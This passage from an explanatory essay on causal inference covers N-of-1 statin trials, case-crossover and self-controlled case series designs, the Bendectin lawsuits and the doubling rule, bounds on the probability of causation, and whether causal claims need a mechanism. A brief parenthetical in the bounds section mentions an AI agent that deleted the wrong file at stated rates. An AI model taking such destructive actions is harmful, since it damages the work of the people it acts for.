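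Statins also cause serious muscle damage in about one extra person per 10,000 each year. SAMSON excluded anyone with a history of dangerous side effects, and StatinWISE excluded people whose blood tests had shown signs of muscle or liver damage. Both trials' results are about ordinary aches, so a doctor should not use them to dismiss a patient with signs of muscle breakdown.

### What an N-of-1 trial needs

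The outcome has to be able to go away and come back. Muscle pain can, but a birth defect or a death cannot.

The effect also has to start and stop quickly compared with the length of a period. SAMSON's periods lasted a month, so the researchers recruited only people whose symptoms had begun within two weeks of starting a statin. The results may not apply to someone who felt well for six months before the pain began.

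*Carry-over*, an effect that persists after the exposure has stopped, can hide a real difference. If a statin still caused pain a month after the patient stopped it, the placebo scores would be too high. StatinWISE reduced this problem by using only scores from the last week of each two-month period. In SAMSON, lingering statin effects would also have raised the scores in the months without tablets, but those scores were low. Expectations can also carry over because patients remember how they felt last month, whereas an AI system can be rerun from exactly the same starting point.

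Finally, the trial needs enough periods. Suppose a patient takes a harmless drug for two months and a placebo for two months, in random order. There are six possible orders, so the chance that the patient's two worst months are both drug months is one in six. With four months of each, there are 70 orders, and the chance that the four worst months are all drug months falls to one in 70. StatinWISE used only eight orders, so a patient unaffected by the statin could have had a one-in-eight chance of scoring worst in exactly the three statin periods.

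### One patient's result and the group's average

At the end of StatinWISE, 113 patients received their own results. Of these, 17 had an average score at least one point higher on the statin and were told that statins might be contributing to their symptoms. Some of the 17 may really have been reacting to the statin, but chance would produce some differences that large. The average across all the patients was slightly lower on the statin, so other patients must have scored higher on placebo.

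Howard and colleagues identify one SAMSON patient who may have had a true reaction to the drug, but it is hard to be sure after searching everyone's results for the most suspicious case. Even if the statin had affected none of the 49 patients who completed the trial, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them had their four worst tablet months on the statin. Repeating the trial on that patient alone would be a much better test, because nobody would be picking the most striking result out of 49.

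The group average is more precise, but a doctor who knows only that the average effect is close to zero cannot tell a patient that the effect on her is zero.

Even a clear result for one patient does not show what caused her original pain. If her symptoms do not return in any statin month, atorvastatin at that dose is probably not causing symptoms now. But the pain that made her stop taking statins two years earlier might have come from a passing illness, from expecting side effects, or from a different statin at a higher dose.

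Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 SAMSON patients were taking statins again, including ten who had stopped some of their trial tablets early because of intolerable symptoms. Seeing their own results may have persuaded them, but the trial had no comparison group of patients who did not see such results, so nobody knows how many would have restarted anyway.

### Phone calls and collisions

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to make phone calls while driving, but drivers make calls on their own, and phone companies record when those calls start and end. *Association between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (Redelmeier and Tibshirani, 1997) used those records to study 699 drivers in Toronto who owned mobile phones and had been in collisions that caused substantial damage but no injuries.

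The study of phone calls and collisions used a *case-crossover design*, which compares a person's exposure just before an event with the same person's exposure at an earlier time. For each driver, it compared phone use during the ten minutes before the collision with phone use during the same ten minutes on the previous day.

| | On the phone the day before | Not on the phone the day before |
|---|---|---|
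| On the phone just before the collision | 13 | 157 |
| Not on the phone just before the collision | 24 | 505 |

The comparison leaves out the 13 drivers who phoned in both periods and the 505 who phoned in neither, because their phone use did not differ between the two. The other 181 phoned in only one of the periods. If calls had no effect on collisions, about as many of them should have phoned on the day before as on the day of the collision. But 24 phoned on the day before and 157 on the day of the collision, which gives a relative risk of 157 divided by 24, or 6.5.

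Fisher's objection about smokers' genes doesn't apply here, because a reckless driver was just as reckless the day before, with the same eyesight, training and genes. Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Core Concepts*, describe the traditional view that researchers use comparisons within a person to answer "why now" and comparisons between people to answer "why me".

The relative risk of 6.5 was too high, because some people had not been driving during the earlier period. In a pilot survey, 35 per cent of drivers had not. Someone sitting at home could not have made a call while driving, so the comparison made phoning at the wheel look rarer than it was. Redelmeier and Tibshirani reduced the relative risk to 4.3 to allow for this. They also reran the analysis on the 72 drivers who were confident that they had driven in both periods, and got 7.0. That figure is less precise and depends on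 what people remembered more than a year later, but it makes days without driving an unlikely explanation for the association.

Another danger was that collisions cause phone calls. About 39 per cent of the drivers called the emergency services afterwards. If the recorded time of a collision was a few minutes late, a call for help could be mistaken for one that caused the crash. When the drivers' statements, police records and emergency calls gave different times, the researchers used the earliest. They may have missed some calls made before a collision as a result, but they avoided counting calls made after it.

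Stress is a harder problem, because a driver who has just had bad news may both phone someone and drive badly, and may not have been upset at the same time the day before. Redelmeier and Tibshirani acknowledged that they could not rule this out, though they doubted that it could explain such a large association. The timing of the calls is also some evidence against it. The relative risk was 4.8 for calls in the last five minutes before a collision, but 1.3 for calls more than 15 minutes before. Stress that lasted all morning should have raised the risk after the earlier calls too.

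Hands-free phones seemed no safer than hand-held ones. The relative risk was 5.9 for hands-free phones and 3.9 for hand-held ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Redelmeier and Tibshirani suggested that the conversation may distract drivers more than holding the phone does. Comparing two versions of an exposure can help show which part of it matters, much as comparing a drug with a placebo separates the drug's effect from the effect of taking a tablet.

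The choice of the earlier period matters too. If an exposure is becoming more common, it will be more frequent just before an event than long before it, even if it is harmless. Comparing phone use with the same day ten years earlier would have made phones look very dangerous, because few of the drivers would have owned one then. Bots and colleagues describe a remedy called the *case-time-control design*. Researchers measure the trend by making the same comparison in people who did not have the event, then divide the first result by the second.

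### A vaccine and low platelets

The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine can occasionally cause idiopathic thrombocytopenic purpura (ITP), an autoimmune disorder in which a shortage of platelets leads to bleeding into the skin. *The methodology of self-controlled case series studies* (Whitaker, Hocine and Farrington, 2009) uses data on 35 children in south-east England who were admitted to hospital with ITP, 44 times in all, during their second year of life. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated children would have been difficult, because 31 of the 35 had the vaccine that year.

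In a *self-controlled case series*, researchers start from the exposure and check whether events cluster after it, whereas in a case-crossover study they start from the event and look back for the exposure. They choose a *risk window*, a period after the exposure when it could plausibly cause harm, and compare the rate of events in that window with the same people's rate at other times. Here the risk window was the six weeks after vaccination, and 13 of the 44 admissions fell in it. After allowing for age, the admission rate in the window was 3.2 times the rate at other times. Most of the excess came between days 15 and 28, when the rate was 6 times as high.

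At a relative risk of 3.2, about four of the 13 admissions would have happened without the vaccine. The method cannot identify which four.

### How fixed traits cancel out

A few lines of algebra show why stable differences between children do not matter. Suppose a child has λ events a day, on average, outside the risk window. This background rate depends on everything about the child that stays the same during the study, such as genes, sex and long-term health. Vaccination multiplies the rate by ρ, the relative risk, during the *r* days of the risk window. The other *c* days are unaffected. The expected numbers of events are then:

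- in the risk window: λρr
- at other times: λc

If the child had one event, the chance that it fell in the risk window is:

λρr / (λρr + λc) = ρr / (ρr + c)

The background rate λ appears in every term on the left, so it cancels. Suppose ρ is 5, the risk window is 42 days and there are 323 other days. The chance that an event falls in the risk window is then 210/533, or 39 per cent. A sickly child with ten times the background rate of a healthy one is much more likely to have an event, but if each child has one, that chance is the same for both.

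If a child has several events, the same applies to each, provided that one event does not make another more likely. Researchers therefore take each child's total number of events as given (*conditioning* on the total) and look only at how those events divide between the risk window and the other days. Children with no events add nothing to this comparison, so researchers can leave them out.

Suppose 20 children each get the vaccine once and have one event during the same 365 days. Eight of the 20 events fall in the 42-day risk window, and the other 12 fall in the remaining 323 days.

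- rate in the risk window: 8/42 = 0.190 events a day
- rate at other times: 12/323 = 0.037 events a day
- relative risk: 0.190/0.037 = about 5.1

The relative risk is often called a *rate ratio* in this kind of study. If the vaccine had no effect, about 2.3 of the 20 events (20 × 42/365) should have fallen in the window, and the chance of eight or more would be roughly one in a thousand. But the calculation does not show how common the harm is, because the ratio would be 5.1 whether the 20 children came from a group of a thousand or ten million.

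Comparing people with themselves cancels out their fixed traits, which can change a result substantially. A study of 70,753 American children with asthma, described by Whitaker and colleagues, at first found 3.3 times the usual rate of asthma attacks in the two weeks after a flu vaccine. Adjusting for age, signs of severity and other differences reduced the ratio to 1.4. When researchers compared the same children's rates at different times, the ratio was 0.98, or no effect. The probable explanation is that children with the worst asthma were the most likely to get the vaccine, and the adjustments captured only part of the difference in severity.

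### Confounders that change over time

Comparing people with themselves does not remove the effect of age, because age changes during the study. *The self-controlled case series method* (Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues, 2005) shows how to adjust for age, using data from ten children in Oxford who had viral meningitis in their second year of life. Nine had received a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine containing the Urabe strain of mumps virus. Five of the ten cases occurred 15 to 35 days after vaccination.

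All nine children had the vaccine early in the age range studied, when meningitis was also more common. The rate in the older half of the range was less than a quarter of the rate in the younger half. Some of the cases soon after vaccination were therefore due to the children's age. Allowing for age reduced the relative risk from about 20 to 12, which is still very high. A larger set of data confirmed a link between the Urabe strain and meningitis, and Britain changed the vaccines it used.

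Rough age groups may not be enough to adjust for age. In a French study of the hepatitis B vaccine and multiple sclerosis, described by Whitaker and colleagues (2009), the relative risk was 2.1 without adjusting for age, 2.0 with 48 one-year age groups, and 1.7 with a method that let the background rate follow any pattern with age. The confidence interval excluded 1 only in the analysis without age adjustment. Seasons can cause the same problem, because people have flu vaccines in the autumn and any illness that becomes more common in winter may seem linked to vaccination.

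### Events that change later exposure

An event can affect whether or when a person is exposed afterwards. Doctors do not give the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to a child with ITP until the child has recovered, so almost no cases appear just before vaccination. If researchers include that time in the comparison period, they underestimate the background rate and overestimate the vaccine's risk.

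Whitaker and colleagues dealt with this by treating the 28 days before vaccination separately. They also counted only each child's first admission, because one child was admitted five times and those admissions were probably connected. The table shows how each choice changed the result.

| Analysis | Relative risk, six weeks after vaccination | Relative risk, days 15 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| All 44 admissions | 3.2 | 6.0 |
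| First admissions only | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| First admissions, 28 days before vaccination treated separately | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| The same, with a more flexible allowance for age | 2.9 | 5.6 |

The estimates vary, but every version has a clear excess in the third and fourth weeks. All the estimates are imprecise because there were only 13 cases in the six weeks. The last estimate, 2.9, has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.0.

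Excluding the days before exposure does not always work. Bots and colleagues explain that a short delay causes bias only if it pushes some people's exposure past the end of the study. If ITP delayed a child's vaccination from March to May of the same study year, excluding the days before vaccination could make the relative risk too low.

Another solution is to observe people only from the time they are exposed, so that earlier events cannot matter. *A self-controlled case series study to measure the risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* did this for people who attended sporting and cultural events in Britain, because anyone who tested positive for COVID-19 beforehand would not have been allowed in. Zerbo, Modaressi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of immune thrombocytopenia after second dose of a measles containing vaccine*, also used only time after vaccination. They studied American children who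 had a measles vaccine between the ages of four and six, usually as a second dose. The rate of ITP in the first six weeks was 1.16 times the rate two to six months after vaccination (confidence interval 0.57 to 2.24). The risk seen in one-year-olds may therefore not apply to older children having a second dose, though the confidence interval includes a doubling.

### Events that end observation

Death is the extreme case, because a person who dies cannot be exposed later. Suppose researchers test whether a drug causes sudden death by studying people who took it and died. None of these people can have died before taking the drug, so if the comparison period includes the months before the first dose, those months will contain no deaths, and even a harmless drug will look lethal.

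Whitaker and colleagues describe a study of whether bupropion, a drug that helps people stop smoking, caused sudden death. The researchers counted each person's observation period from the first prescription to a fixed date in November 2003, even for people who had died before then, because ending it at death would have made its length depend on the outcome. Of 121 sudden deaths, 2 came in the first 28 days of treatment. The relative risk was 0.5, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 2.05, so the study found no evidence that the drug caused sudden death but could not rule out a doubling of the risk.

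A case-crossover study that uses only data from before a death does not have this problem, because nothing after the death enters the comparison.

Neither design works well if researchers are more likely to learn of an event because it followed an exposure. Doctors are more likely to report an illness that begins three days after a vaccination than one that begins three months after, so reports of suspected side effects will cluster soon after vaccination even if the illnesses do not. Whitaker and colleagues therefore advise against using such reports for a self-controlled case series. Hospital records are less prone to this bias because hospitals log admissions whether or not anyone suspects the vaccine.

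## The Bendectin lawsuits: from a raised risk to one person's injury

An N-of-1 trial cannot show what caused a birth defect, so families who sued over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had to rely on studies of other people's children to argue that the drug had injured their own.

### The Daubert case

About 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took Bendectin between 1957 and 1982. Two of their sons became the plaintiffs in the best-known lawsuit. Jason Daubert was born without part of his right arm and without three fingers on one hand. Eric Schuller was born without one hand and with one leg shorter than the other. In *William Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, their lawyer argued before the Supreme Court that the exposure had come in the first two months of pregnancy.

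Thalidomide had caused similar defects, so the families' suspicion was natural. But limb defects also occur in slightly fewer than one in 1,000 births without any drug. At that rate, 17.5 million pregnancies would produce just under 17,500 affected babies even if Bendectin were harmless, so case reports alone were weak evidence against it. William McBride, who had warned about thalidomide, also blamed Bendectin for birth defects, and was later accused of falsifying data in the paper where he made the claim.

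Some of the plaintiffs' experts had reanalysed other scientists' studies and thought they saw a link between Bendectin and birth defects. Others pointed to defects in laboratory animals, or to the drug's chemical similarity to other suspected causes of defects. But every published study had concluded that Bendectin did not cause birth defects.

*The First Daubert Motion* (2026) describes another Bendectin case, in which an expert named Done accepted that the studies showed little or nothing individually but argued that they combined like the pieces of a mosaic. Combining studies can reveal an effect that each study is too small to detect, as it did for statins and muscle pain. But the method has to be sound, and a federal court found serious faults in Done's.

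A trial court dismissed the Daubert case in 1989, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 1991 because most scientists did not accept the experts' approach. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance was the wrong test and that judges had to decide whether expert testimony rested on valid scientific reasoning and helped answer the question in dispute. The justices sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, where Judge Kozinski ruled against the families again in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995).

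Kozinski did not require a mechanism. If 50 people get food poisoning after eating at the same restaurant, he wrote, we can blame the food even if none is left to test. He was more troubled that none of the experts had studied Bendectin and limb defects before the lawyers hired them, and that none had published their work on it in a scientific journal. He would have let most of them try to show that their methods were sound, but he thought their conclusions would still not be enough.

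All but one of the experts would say only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" birth defects. That is a claim about general causation, but the families had to prove single-case causation. Only Dr Palmer said the drug had caused both boys' injuries, and he could not explain how he had ruled out other causes. California law required the families to show that Bendectin more likely than not caused the injuries. Kozinski reasoned that, in statistical terms, the drug had to more than double the risk, from one limb defect per 1,000 births to over two. None of the experts claimed that it did.

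### Where the doubling rule comes from

Let p₀ be the rate of the outcome without the exposure and p₁ the rate with it, so that the relative risk, RR, is p₁/p₀. If there is no confounding, exposed people would have had the outcome at the rate p₀ anyway. The extra cases are therefore p₁ − p₀, and their share of all exposed cases is the *excess fraction*:

excess fraction = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = (RR − 1)/RR

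The excess fraction exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds 2. *Causality and Association* (2007) gives the example of a relative risk of 5, for which the excess fraction is 80 per cent.

Suppose 100,000 pregnant women take a drug, and 100 of their babies would have had limb defects even without it. The table shows what would happen if every affected family sued and the court used only the doubling rule.

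| Relative risk | Babies with defects | Extra cases | Excess fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% | All 150 families lose |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% | All 200 families lose |
| 2.5 | 250 | 150 | 60% | All 250 families win |

At a relative risk of 1.5, the families of 50 children the drug injured get nothing, while at 2.5, the families of 100 children it did not injure receive damages. Kozinski accepted that the rule would leave some injured people without compensation. But he thought compensating everyone the drug might have harmed would also be unfair, and that courts could not avoid some unfairness when they had to rely on probabilities.

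The published studies found no raised risk from Bendectin, so the families' evidence was weak whatever the threshold. The threshold matters more for exposures that cause harm without doubling the risk. Kozinski wrote that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation", but that does not follow, because the probability of causation can be higher than the excess fraction.

### Cases that would have come later

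In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, whereas 18 would have done so without the radiation. The relative risk is 1.33 and the excess fraction is 6/24, or 25 per cent.

The radiation may have caused mutations that gave six men leukaemia and had no effect on the other 18. The probability of causation for a randomly chosen patient is then 25 per cent. Or it may have brought on leukaemia five years early in every man who was going to get it. In that case, six cases that would have occurred after the 20-year period fall within it, the other 18 occur sooner than they would have, and the radiation harmed all 24 men. A larger study that counted only cases over 20 years could not distinguish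 the two possibilities.

Whether an exposure that makes an illness happen earlier counts as its cause depends on the definition. If a cause must change whether a man has had leukaemia by the end of the 20 years, the radiation did not cause the illness in 18 of the men, who would have had it by then anyway. But Greenland and Robins point out that a machine gun that kills a soldier is the cause of his death, even if a shell would have killed him ten seconds later. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts also treat an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later. Under that definition, the excess fraction can greatly underestimate the share of cases that the exposure caused.

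*ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on the legal blog Tortini, argues that researchers can deal with this by calculating the relative risk separately for different periods after exposure. That would help with the soldiers, because leukaemia that came five years early would show up in the figures for the separate periods.

But the excess fraction can understate the share of deaths that an exposure caused. Greenland and Robins give the example of an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life in a population that would otherwise die at a constant rate. The exposed people die at twice the usual rate in every period, so the excess fraction is 50 per cent, although the exposure hastened every death. An exposure that added a separate risk of death, equal to the existing one, would produce the same death rates but cause only half the deaths. Telling these two cases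 apart requires some knowledge of how the exposure works.

This problem hardly arises with limb defects, because a baby either has one at birth or does not.

### Bounds on the probability of causation

The excess fraction can also be too low if the exposure prevents the outcome in some people. Suppose that 12 of every 100 exposed people have an outcome, compared with 3 of every 100 unexposed people, and that there is no confounding. (The AI agent in the opening section deleted the wrong file at these rates with and without an added line in its system prompt.) Then 3 of the 100 exposed people would have had the outcome without the exposure. But those 3 need not be among the 12 who had it, since the exposure might have protected them while harming others. The table shows the two extremes.

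| | Exposure never prevents the outcome | Exposure prevents it whenever it can |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome only if exposed | 9 | 12 |
| Have it either way | 3 | 0 |
| Have it only if not exposed | 0 | 3 |
| Never have it | 88 | 85 |
| **Probability of causation** | **9/12 = 75%** | **12/12 = 100%** |

Both columns show 12 cases with the exposure and 3 without it, so a study that measures only these two rates cannot distinguish between the columns. The probability of causation is between 75 and 100 per cent, and it is exactly 75 per cent only if the exposure never prevents the outcome.

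Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, give the general bounds for an unconfounded exposure, which they credit to earlier work by Robins and Greenland. Writing PC for the probability of causation:

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

The lower bound on the probability of causation is the excess fraction, or zero if the exposure does not raise the risk. The upper bound is usually 100 per cent, but it can be lower for common outcomes. For example, if 90 per cent of exposed people and 60 per cent of unexposed people have the outcome, the probability of causation is between 33 and 44 per cent.

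A relative risk above 2 therefore makes causation more likely than not, provided there is no confounding and the person resembles the people studied. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, stress that a relative risk below 2 does not make causation less likely than not. If the rates were 4 per cent with exposure and 3 per cent without, the probability of causation could be anywhere from 25 to 100 per cent.

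The top of that range requires an unusual exposure that prevents every case that would otherwise have occurred and causes slightly more new ones. A plaintiff has to prove the case, and such a wide range is not enough to do that without other evidence. But it should not count against the plaintiff either.

### When people choose their own exposure

People who choose to take a drug may differ from those who do not, and comparing them with participants in a randomised trial can sometimes narrow the bounds. A shorter version of the same paper, *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), illustrates this with an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who had chosen to take a painkiller.

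In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, an excess fraction of only 12.5 per cent. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who did not. At the trial's rate of 14 in 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among those who did not take it already account for that total. The two users who died must therefore have died because of the drug, and the probability that it killed Mr A is 100 per cent.

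The logic is correct, but a small change in the data can greatly change the result. If 15 in 1,000 people had died without the drug in the trial, rather than 14, the lower bound would fall from 100 per cent to zero. The trial participants must also represent the same population as the people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers to show what combining the two kinds of data can do. A real court would rarely have figures precise enough for this method.

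### Which group a person belongs to

The probability of causation also depends on which group the plaintiff is compared with. Kozinski recognised this in a footnote about a birth defect that both smoking and drinking can cause. A study of all mothers might find a relative risk of 1.5 for smoking, but a mother who smoked and never drank might show that the relative risk among non-drinkers was above 2. The figures below are invented. In them, half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers drink.

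| Group | Defects per 1,000 births, non-smokers | Defects per 1,000 births, smokers | Relative risk | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-drinkers | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 60% |
| Drinkers | 5 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 23% |
| All mothers | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 33% |

Smoking adds 1.5 defects per 1,000 births in both groups. A non-drinker would win under the doubling rule if the court compared her with other non-drinkers, but lose if it compared her with all mothers. The figures in each comparison are correct, and the difficulty of choosing which group to use is called the *reference-class problem*.

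Using the narrowest possible group does not solve the problem, because the mother also has a particular age, diet and set of genes, and soon nobody in the study will match her. In *The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome*, Freedman and Stark (1999) questioned using a relative risk of 2 to decide individual cases. Tian and Pearl describe them as arguing that population studies cannot account for everything specific to a plaintiff, and that the relevant group should share the plaintiff's characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that if a court knew every relevant detail, the probability of causation would always be zero or one. They interpret "more probable than not" to mean that courts should use the most specific characteristics for which there are reliable data.

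That rule is workable, but the answer then depends partly on what researchers happened to record. More detail can also help when the plaintiff's own characteristics are unknown. *Stratified Analysis of `Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) shows that calculating the bounds within subgroups and then combining them can narrow the range for the whole population.

### What courts and statisticians still dispute

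American courts have not agreed on whether a plaintiff needs a relative risk above 2. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists two radiation cases in which appeals courts rejected trial judges' use of the threshold. One was a 1999 decision about the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and the other was the Ninth Circuit's own 2002 decision about the Hanford nuclear site.

*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, takes a middle position. It accepts a relative risk above 2 as sufficient proof of causation if the plaintiff is typical of the people studied and no other evidence in the case contradicts it. If the relative risk is below 2, the court should consider it together with the other evidence.

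Another proposal is to drop the threshold and pay each person a share of the full damages. With a relative risk of 1.5, all 150 families in the earlier example would receive a third of a full award, and the company would pay the equivalent of 50 full awards, one for each extra case. But Greenland and Robins note that someone still has to choose the right share. For the soldiers with leukaemia, it could be 25 or 100 per cent. Shares for different causes can also add up to more than 100 per cent. Some people get lung cancer only because they were exposed to both smoking and asbestos, so each exposure is a cause of the whole illness.

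Statisticians largely agree on the mathematics of the bounds but disagree about when the assumptions are reasonable enough for a court to rely on. Larger studies of the same kind will not settle that disagreement. Dawid and colleagues show that evidence about the steps between exposure and outcome can sometimes narrow the bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to do this when researchers know only part of the causal structure.

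## Childbed fever and heart-rhythm drugs: whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Evidence about the steps between an exposure and an outcome can help a court estimate the probability of causation. Some philosophers go further and argue that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing that a mechanism exists. Their critics reply that demanding a mechanism has led to deaths. Two episodes show why the dispute is hard to settle. Doctors rejected an effective measure against childbed fever because they could not see how it would work. Later, because they thought they knew how heart-rhythm drugs would help, doctors prescribed them to patients, and the drugs killed some of them.

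### Handwashing in Vienna

In the 1840s Vienna's maternity hospital had two clinics, and women in the first died far more often than women in the second. The main cause was childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth. Medical students worked in the first clinic but not in the second. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the hospital, concluded that the students were carrying something harmful on their hands, and in 1847 he had them start washing their hands in a chlorine solution. Sinclair (1909), in *Semmelweis*, gives the number of deaths before and after the handwashing began.

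| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1846, before chlorine washing | 459 of 4,010 women (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1848, a full year of chlorine washing | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

The risk of dying after giving birth in the first clinic fell from about four times that in the second to about the same. Mortality in the second clinic also halved, so something else may have improved in both. But if mortality in the first clinic had fallen only by the same proportion, about 194 women would have died there in 1848 rather than 45. The James Lind Library's *How dramatic were the effects of handwashing on maternal mortality* uses a month-by-month analysis to estimate that handwashing reduced mortality by 8.9 percentage points.

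Semmelweis proposed a mechanism for childbed fever, in which women's bodies absorbed decaying animal matter that then made their blood decay. Many doctors rejected his conclusions. According to *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (Broadbent 2011), the main reason they gave was that he had no plausible account of how the disease spread. Germ theory provided one some decades later.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

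After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent deaths. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) sets out this reasoning as a chain: the drug reaches the heart and changes its electrical activity, the extra beats become rarer, and the patient is less likely to die.

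The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether patients on the drugs lived longer. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, and randomly assigned only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients on these two drugs, 56 (7.7 per cent) had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The relative risk was 2.5, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5, and the researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

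All these patients had responded to a drug as doctors expected, so the early steps in the reasoning were sound. But doctors were wrong to assume that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The extra beats were a *surrogate outcome*, something that doctors measure in place of what matters to patients. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) cites an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War.

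The trial's final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), attributes 43 deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo to disturbed heart rhythm, and concludes that the mechanisms behind the excess deaths were unknown. The trial showed that the drugs were killing people without needing a known mechanism to do so. Doctors had previously believed that the drugs saved lives because there was a convincing mechanism by which they could.

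### The Russo-Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a general rule about such cases. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, states it in terms of two conditions. Investigators have normally established that one thing causes another in medicine only if they have established:

- an appropriate correlation between the supposed cause and its effect, and
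- the existence of a mechanism by which the cause produces the effect, and which can account for the correlation.

An exposure and an outcome are appropriately correlated if they are still statistically dependent when all potential confounders are held fixed. This must be true of the whole population, since a correlation in a small sample may be due to chance.

A claim is *established* when it meets the standard for being used as evidence in judging other claims. That requires great confidence that the claim is true and that later findings will not overturn it. Like Hill, Williamson treats whether to act as a separate question, and accepts that a precaution may be sensible on weaker evidence.

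The word "normally" allows for exceptions, mostly involving things that do not happen. Failing to treat a patient may cause a blood clot, but no physical process connects the missing treatment to the clot. In other exceptions, another cause would have produced the effect anyway, so the cause and effect may not be correlated.

The thesis calls for both conditions, so Williamson counts failures of purely mechanistic reasoning as support for it. Before CAST, for example, doctors had a mechanism for the heart-rhythm drugs but had not established that patients who took them were more likely to survive.

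### Knowing that a mechanism exists without knowing what it is

Howick offers several counterexamples to the thesis. People took aspirin for pain for a century before anyone identified how it works. Doctors still do not understand general anaesthesia well. They also suppress tremors in advanced Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, which delivers electrical pulses through implanted electrodes, although researchers are unsure how it works.

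Williamson replies that the thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, which investigators can have without knowing its details. Clinical trials can provide this evidence by ruling out other explanations. Suppose many independent, well-conducted trials find a large effect, and investigators have ruled out chance, bias and confounding. Suppose also that the treatment came before the outcome and that nothing else scientists know counts against a mechanism. The remaining explanation is that the treatment causes the outcome, and it must do so through some mechanism.

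Howick had already discussed a version of this reply, which Williamson had sent him. He thought it circular, because a mechanism that investigators infer from an effect cannot give them any further reason to believe in the effect. He also thought Williamson was conceding that good comparative studies could be enough.

Howick is right that the trials alone justify the conclusions in these cases. The thesis makes a practical difference only when the trials leave some doubt, or when other knowledge makes a mechanism very unlikely. Williamson thinks trials and other studies of patients are rarely enough on their own to establish a cause. Among the evaluations by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, he finds perhaps one example where they were enough, the evidence that mists from strong inorganic acids cause cancer.

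Broadbent also distinguishes a mechanism's existence from its details, but uses the distinction against the thesis. He accepts that saying smoking causes lung cancer means saying that some mechanism links them, but people can know that something exists without knowing what it is. Turks knew for centuries that adding water makes the spirit raki go cloudy, and did not need chemistry to know it. Broadbent calls discovering mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method" of deciding whether there is a cause.

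He adds that a demand to identify mechanisms would never end, because each mechanism is made up of smaller causal steps that would need identified mechanisms of their own. This is a serious problem for anyone who demands the details of a mechanism, but Williamson doesn't demand them. In *Mechanistic evidence*, Illari finds the original thesis ambiguous about what sort of evidence it requires, how much, and about which mechanism, and she defends only two of its weaker versions.

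The Semmelweis case is harder for Russo and Williamson. In 2007 they cited it as an example of a claim that doctors did not accept until germ theory supplied a mechanism. If they meant that the doctors were right to wait, Broadbent argues, then without the discovery of germs, doctors today could still reasonably dismiss handwashing, however many hospitals had tried it successfully. Williamson's 2019 version of the thesis avoids that conclusion, because enough successful trials would show that a mechanism existed. Semmelweis's own theory does not help to justify his claim about handwashing either way, since epidemiologists now accept the claim but reject his theory of decaying blood.

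### What a mechanism can add

The main argument for the thesis is that correlations have many explanations besides causation. Researchers can adjust only for the confounders they have thought of, and they may have measured the outcome differently in the exposed group. Two things can also increase over the same years for unrelated reasons, as coeliac disease and HIV did. Knowing something about the mechanism helps researchers decide which other factors to measure and whether the supposed effect could be the cause.

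For example, a large international study and a Swedish study both found a correlation between the heaviest mobile phone use and certain cancers. According to Williamson, IARC judged the evidence for a mechanism weak and did not consider causation established.

In 2000 Leonard Leibovici randomly divided 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and someone said a prayer for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, even though these had ended years before the prayer. Williamson argues that anyone who ranks trials above all other evidence has no good reason to reject this result. He rejects the claim that the prayer shortened the fevers and stays because well-confirmed science rules out any mechanism.

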